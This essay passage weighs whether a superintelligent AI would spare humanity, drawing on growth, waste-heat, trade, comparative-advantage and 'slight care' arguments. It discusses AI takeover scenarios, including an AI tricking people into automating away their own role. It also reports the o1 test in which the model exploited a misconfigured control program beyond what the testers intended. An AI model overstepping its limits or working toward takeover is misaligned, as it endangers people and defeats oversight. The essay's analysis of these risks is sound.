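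The assumptions matter more, because the economy would have to double about every two and a half years for three centuries. At 2.07 percent a year, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes as the historical trend, reaching a dollar per atom of the Earth would take about 4,000 years. Some forecasters expect much faster growth. The same paper cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30 percent a year or more by the end of this decade, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. Neither forecast extends to 2300.

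A dollar per atom is also only an average, so it can't show that anyone would want a particular anthill. World output already comes to more than $700,000 for every square kilometre of land, but nobody would pay that for an ordinary square kilometre of the Sahara. The calculation does show how quickly a steadily growing economy outgrows any fixed stock of matter. Yudkowsky's own argument doesn't depend on it, since he has said he expects growth of about 5 percent a year until the AI suddenly kills everyone.

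### Waste heat

If energy use also grew by 33 percent a year, people would have to worry about heat long before atoms became valuable. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith put the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 5.47 million exajoules a year. The planet reflects 30 percent and absorbs the rest, 3.83 million exajoules. One percent of that is about 38,300 exajoules, 60 times the world's current annual energy use. At 33 percent a year, energy use would reach that level in about 14 years.

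Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the warming that results:

Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + *x*)^(1/4) − 1],

where *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvins and *x* is the extra heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. The fourth root appears because a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a small rise is enough to shed 1 percent more heat. With *T* = 288 and *x* = 0.01, the warming is 0.7°C. But the formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Feedbacks like these probably multiply the warming by two or three, making it roughly 2°C.

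Waste heat is a trivial problem today. Balbi and Lingam calculate that it adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have released. Sixty times as much waste heat would add 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the gases that are already changing the climate. This could happen without anyone intending harm or burning coal.

Two degrees of warming would not exterminate humanity. Ten times as much heat would warm the planet by about 7°C before feedbacks, and by much more with them. A machine industry that kept doubling would produce that much heat after three or four more doublings. MIRI's "few months" timeline would require still more power, because the oceans take decades to warm fully.

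The calculation applies to fusion, fission and fossil fuels. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the sunlight they use would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway, but they need a lot of space. If panels yield 50 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, then sixty times today's energy use would need about 24 million square kilometres of them, an area the size of North America and larger than all the world's cropland. The machine could put them in deserts, at sea or in orbit, and if it were indifferent to humans, it would choose whichever option took the fewest resources.

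### Whether AI needs people

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), reject the idea that cleverer species naturally exterminate less clever ones. They write that when one species drives another extinct, it does so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They argue that AI was doing none of these to humans, because it got its energy, chips and raw materials from people, it couldn't physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate was small and under human control.

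Their best example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, which may have helped cause a mass extinction by altering the atmosphere. They use it to show that intelligence doesn't decide such events. It also shows that a form of life can do enormous damage without hostility.

Their stronger argument is that an AI would depend on people until it had automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and internet cables, and the logistics connecting them. Until then, they argue, a superintelligence would recognize that it needed humans and try to preserve them, as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Each major step towards full automation would also give people a chance to intervene.

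Examples from nature give this some support. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. Humans could eradicate bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. A large difference in power therefore doesn't rule out a relationship that benefits both sides.

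In late 2026 the industries on Richards and colleagues' list still need people, though parts of them run with very little human labour. More than four million industrial robots work in the world's factories, driverless trucks have hauled iron ore in Western Australia for more than a decade, and the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has run lines where robots build other robots unattended for weeks. But people still repair these machines, and no one has automated the whole chain from ore to working computer. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its electricity and spare parts.

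An AI's dependence on humans protects them only while it lasts. Horses were also indispensable until engines improved. Even now, this dependence might not protect everyone, because the energy industry employs roughly 70 million people, less than 1 percent of humanity. Those workers do, however, also need farmers, doctors and towns. An AI that understood its dependence would also have a reason to end it, perhaps by paying or tricking people to get them to build the machines that would replace them.

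Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's dependence on humans would end completely. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of their book's online supplement, they point out that a human working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone. They argue that if a superintelligence wanted a variety of viewpoints, it could design AI minds that were more diverse than humans and cheaper to run. But chess doesn't require mines or power stations, so the example is weak evidence about how soon machines could run those.

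Richards and colleagues expected robotics to keep lagging behind software, because programs can copy themselves almost instantly and hardware can't. A superintelligence might shorten the delay by designing better robots, but it would still have to build and test them. How long that would take is unknown, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is trying to estimate how quickly such an AI could develop new physical technology.

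## Whether trade or a little care would spare humans

An AI that no longer depended on people might still trade with them, because people can talk and ants can't. Grace (2023) uses this difference to argue against the retort that "we don't trade with ants." The retort implies that the strong never need to trade with the weak because they can take whatever they want, which Grace thinks is mistaken even about ants.

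### Why nobody hires ants

Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue into a crack. Grace priced one job, cleaning the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million eats 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raised the wage to $5 a day to draw them away from foraging. To estimate their output, she used meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she expected on the floor. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

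These are guesses, but ants would still be worth hiring even if the true wage were several times higher. Nobody hires them because nobody can explain the job to them or tell them they'll be paid. An ant may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. Even crude communication would help both sides. If ants could understand an offer of honey in the garden, they could leave the kitchen before the exterminator came. An AI could talk to people, so Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply. A superintelligence might have many ideas that no human could follow, but people could understand an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you".

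Being able to talk doesn't guarantee safety, though. European settlers in North America bought furs from Native Americans and signed hundreds of treaties with them, then took most of their land anyway. Yudkowsky mentions this case in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), and remarks that the Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. Warning people to move also doesn't help if they have nowhere to go.

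### Whether human work would be worth its upkeep

People who expect trade to continue often cite the law of comparative advantage, usually credited to the economist David Ricardo. It says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia spends 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

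This calculation assumes that the Sylvanians continue to exist. Freedonia gains one hour from the trade, but if it could save two hours by removing the Sylvanians and putting its own machines on their land, the law of comparative advantage would give it no selfish reason not to. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but most of them no longer did enough useful work to justify feeding them.

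For humans, the equivalent of hay is mostly farmland. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels yielding 50 watts per square metre would produce 100 kilowatts on that area, a thousand times the 100 watts a human body runs on. To earn the land, a person would have to do something the machine valued more than anything it could do with 100 kilowatts. This overstates what people would have to earn while there are empty deserts to cover with panels, and a machine that wanted to feed people could do it on much less land. But it gives some idea of how valuable human work would have to be if land became scarce.

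In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares similarly expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Grace concedes that humans will eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to humans. She doubts this will happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and thinks people might keep some niche jobs for a while.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that he had ignored the drawbacks of violence. People would fight back, laws and norms would stand in the way, and other AIs might stop trusting an AI that preyed on weaker parties. Since human bodies contain little that a machine couldn't get elsewhere, even small drawbacks could outweigh the gain. Another commenter answered that an AI with advanced nanotechnology and no equals would face almost none of these drawbacks. The objection is therefore much stronger if many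 AIs of similar power are bound by shared laws than if one AI is far ahead of everyone.

Humans could also offer to help the AI while it still needs them, in return for a small share of its later wealth. But they would have to know whether it meant to keep the promise. If they could read its intentions that well, they could probably also build an AI that would spare them without such a deal.

### Bees

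Honeybees gain a lot from being useful to people. Beekeepers house them, feed them syrup in lean months and treat them for mites. They also take the honey, replace ageing queens and try to stop colonies from swarming, which is how colonies naturally reproduce. American beekeepers truck well over a million hives to California every year to pollinate almonds. They often lose 40 percent or more of their colonies in a year and replace them by splitting the survivors, so the arrangement helps honeybees survive as a kind much more than it helps individual colonies survive.

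It also covers only the bees that people find useful. There are about 20,000 bee species, and most have no keepers. Nobody has seen Franklin's bumblebee, a species from Oregon and California, since 2006. An AI that kept humans for their usefulness could similarly decide how many to keep, which ones, and how they should live. Some optimists accept the comparison with domestication and reply that pet cats don't seem to suffer much from it. But having no say in an owner's plans would be a much greater loss for people than it is for cats.

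### The price of sunlight

If humans have nothing to sell, their survival depends on whether the AI cares about them. Some optimists think even this is unnecessary, because the solar system is so large that an AI could leave the Earth alone at almost no cost. Yudkowsky's essay works out the cost. The fraction of the Sun's light that the Earth intercepts is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²,

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres, and *d* is its distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. The result is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to a stranger just because he can afford to.

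Commenters pointed out that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault spends money on his own goals. Even if he gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. Other commenters replied that humanity would only be asking to keep what it already has. That makes the request more sympathetic, but it helps only if the superintelligence responds to sympathy.

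Yudkowsky agrees that the sum is trivial for an AI that wants people alive. The bodies of eight billion people run on 800 gigawatts, about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. That share of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent, though growing food would take more energy. The size of the solar system therefore matters very little to either side's argument. An AI won't spare people unless it wants to, and if it does, even a small solar system would be enough.

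### How little care would be enough

In the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says an AI would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity. But he thinks creating that much care is as hard as making the AI care completely. He compares it to running Windows 11 only occasionally, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11.

Christiano thinks slight care could arise without anyone solving the whole problem. He estimates that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on the environment, on fictional characters and on gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Humans evolved a little kindness toward weaker creatures without anyone designing them to have it. Developers train AIs to imitate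 humans and to treat them well, which seems to him at least as promising a start. He concedes that long enough training in situations where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

Greenblatt reaches a similar view in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay would lose the AI some resources because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. A spacecraft leaving now could ever reach only places within about 16 billion light years, and this limit shrinks by about one light year a year. A year's delay therefore loses about one part in five billion of the reachable volume, which fits his estimate of less than a billionth.

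He then guesses there is an 85 percent chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to spare people. The motive could be its own, or it could come from others who would reward it for sparing them, such as aliens it might meet later. He puts the chance that slight care would fail anyway at 20 percent, because the AI might be in a great hurry, might be racing other AIs, or might never act on such a minor wish. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 percent chance that slight care exists and is enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, he expects about half of humanity to die on average. One reader who accepted much of this reasoning put the chance that the AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

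There is also a mathematical gap between caring slightly and spending slightly. Suppose an AI divides its resources *R* between its main project, *x*, and humans, *y*, and gives humans a weight *w* of one billionth. If it maximizes

(1 − *w*) ln *x* + *w* ln *y*,

the best choice is *y* = *wR*, so humans get a billionth of everything and could live very well. If it maximizes (1 − *w*)*x* + *wy* instead, the best choice is *y* = 0. The logarithms in the first formula mean that each extra galaxy is worth less to the AI than the one before, and the second AI never tires of galaxies. Slight care of the second kind saves people only if the AI values their survival more than the resources it would cost, and a billionth of the reachable universe is still at least one whole galaxy. Nobody knows which formula would be closer to a real superintelligence's preferences.

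### What form the care might take

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slight care would take a form people wanted. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, argues that people who love nature would still remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and that an AI that liked humans might similarly alter humans. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

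Many of these futures contain living people, so the examples cast more doubt on human welfare than on human survival. The two sides' forecasts also differ partly because they define death differently. Soares thinks an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he counts the destruction of everyone's bodies as death. Greenblatt doesn't count it as death if an AI copies someone's brain into a computer with that person's consent.

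### What humans spend on nature

Humans give other species far more than a billionth of their income. UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) puts spending on nature-based solutions at $220 billion in 2023. UNEP wants this to reach $571 billion a year by 2030, which Scimex's *For every dollar we spend protecting nature, we spend $30 destroying it* (2026) equates to 0.5 percent of the world's output. The 2023 spending is therefore about 0.2 percent, roughly two million times Christiano and Greenblatt's billionth. Not all of it reflects care for other species, since nature-based solutions include planting trees to cool cities.

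This spending hasn't stopped species loss, largely because humans put $7.3 trillion a year into activities that damage nature. A conservation budget can save a particular species of whale or antelope while the rest of the economy clears forests. An AI civilization could be similar, with some AIs protecting people and many others ignoring them.

But the comparison also gives the optimists some support. Protecting every threatened species would require humans to give up a good deal of farmland, timber and cheap energy. If Greenblatt is right about what sparing humanity would require, an AI as generous as humans would have to give up almost nothing to do so.

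### Humans as designers

Humans are building AI, whereas ants had no part in shaping human minds. One forum commenter imagined ants that had made people find them as lovable as puppies, and find it as painful to hurt one as to touch a hot stove. Builders with minds like that would go to great trouble to avoid an anthill.

Such feelings are hard to instil in an AI. Developers shape its motives only indirectly, by adjusting a huge network of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different motives could produce the same good behaviour during training. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans invented contraception.

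Yudkowsky's sunlight essay gives an example from 2024, when OpenAI was testing an early version of its o1 model on a hacking exercise. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden text, but a bug kept the server from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control program on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the text. OpenAI had trained the model to keep trying on hard problems, and it did so in a way the testers hadn't intended. The incident did no damage, and it shows that training strongly influences what an AI does. Ants never had that advantage over humans, though developers would need much finer control to rely on it with a superintelligence.

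### Instructions from ants

Conitzer asks what people would do with such control, setting aside whether it is possible. He imagines ants that have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans. In the first, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but they never study disease and are helpless when the ants start dying. In the second, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters to release there.

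Later versions avoid the anteater farms by limiting what the humans may do. Humans who may only give advice cannot explain a fungal infection to an ant. If they may act only in ways that ants recognize, they can steer infected ants away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal. In the sixth memoir, they may do anything except alter the anthill, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to the anthill's safety. In the last, a council debates whether ants would want to travel near the speed of light if they could understand the idea.

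Conitzer admits that the analogy is strained, since ants didn't create humans, and thinks many alignment researchers may have in mind an AI much closer to human level, which people could still usefully instruct. His argument is most worrying for anyone who hopes a superintelligence will give humanity a splendid future. A request to be left alive is simpler, and the ants in the sixth memoir are very safe, but the anteater farms show that even a simple goal can go wrong when the agent pursuing it has options nobody thought to forbid.

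### Intelligence and the way out

Two articles from September 2026 suggest that a superintelligence would spare people without detailed instructions to do so. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival. He expects that if he is wrong, other powerful AIs will help people fight back. He worries more about humans using AI to hurt each other.

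The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Humans are intelligent enough to understand what an orangutan loses when its forest is cleared, and they still clear it. Franzen's hope would be more plausible if there were moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on. Conitzer takes this possibility seriously, but warns that the right thing to do might be something humans would hate, such as letting humanity gradually die out.

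In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, Kornetzke (2026) asks why a superintelligent machine would fight eight billion people over one planet when nearly everything else within reach is empty. He adds that anyone who imagines it inventing unknown technology to defeat humanity should also imagine it inventing ways to avoid the conflict. This is a fair objection to treating extinction as certain, but an indifferent machine would take the peaceful option only if it lost nothing by doing so. Yudkowsky told Bankless that an AI would give up a slight head start in colonizing space if it left the Earth untouched.

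Kornetzke also suggests that a machine interested in knowledge would protect the biosphere, because destroying it would be like burning the only copy of a library four billion years in the making. But the machine could copy some of that information first. If there are ten million species with genomes averaging a billion letters, storing one genome from each would take about 2.5 petabytes, which fits easily in one data centre. Genomes leave out most of what animals learn and how ecosystems work, so a curious machine would have reason to keep living specimens for longer, but it might not need eight billion humans for that.

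Some AIs might still choose to leave, or want very little. Yudkowsky imagines one that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothers anyone. He writes that the company that built it would consider it a failure and build another.
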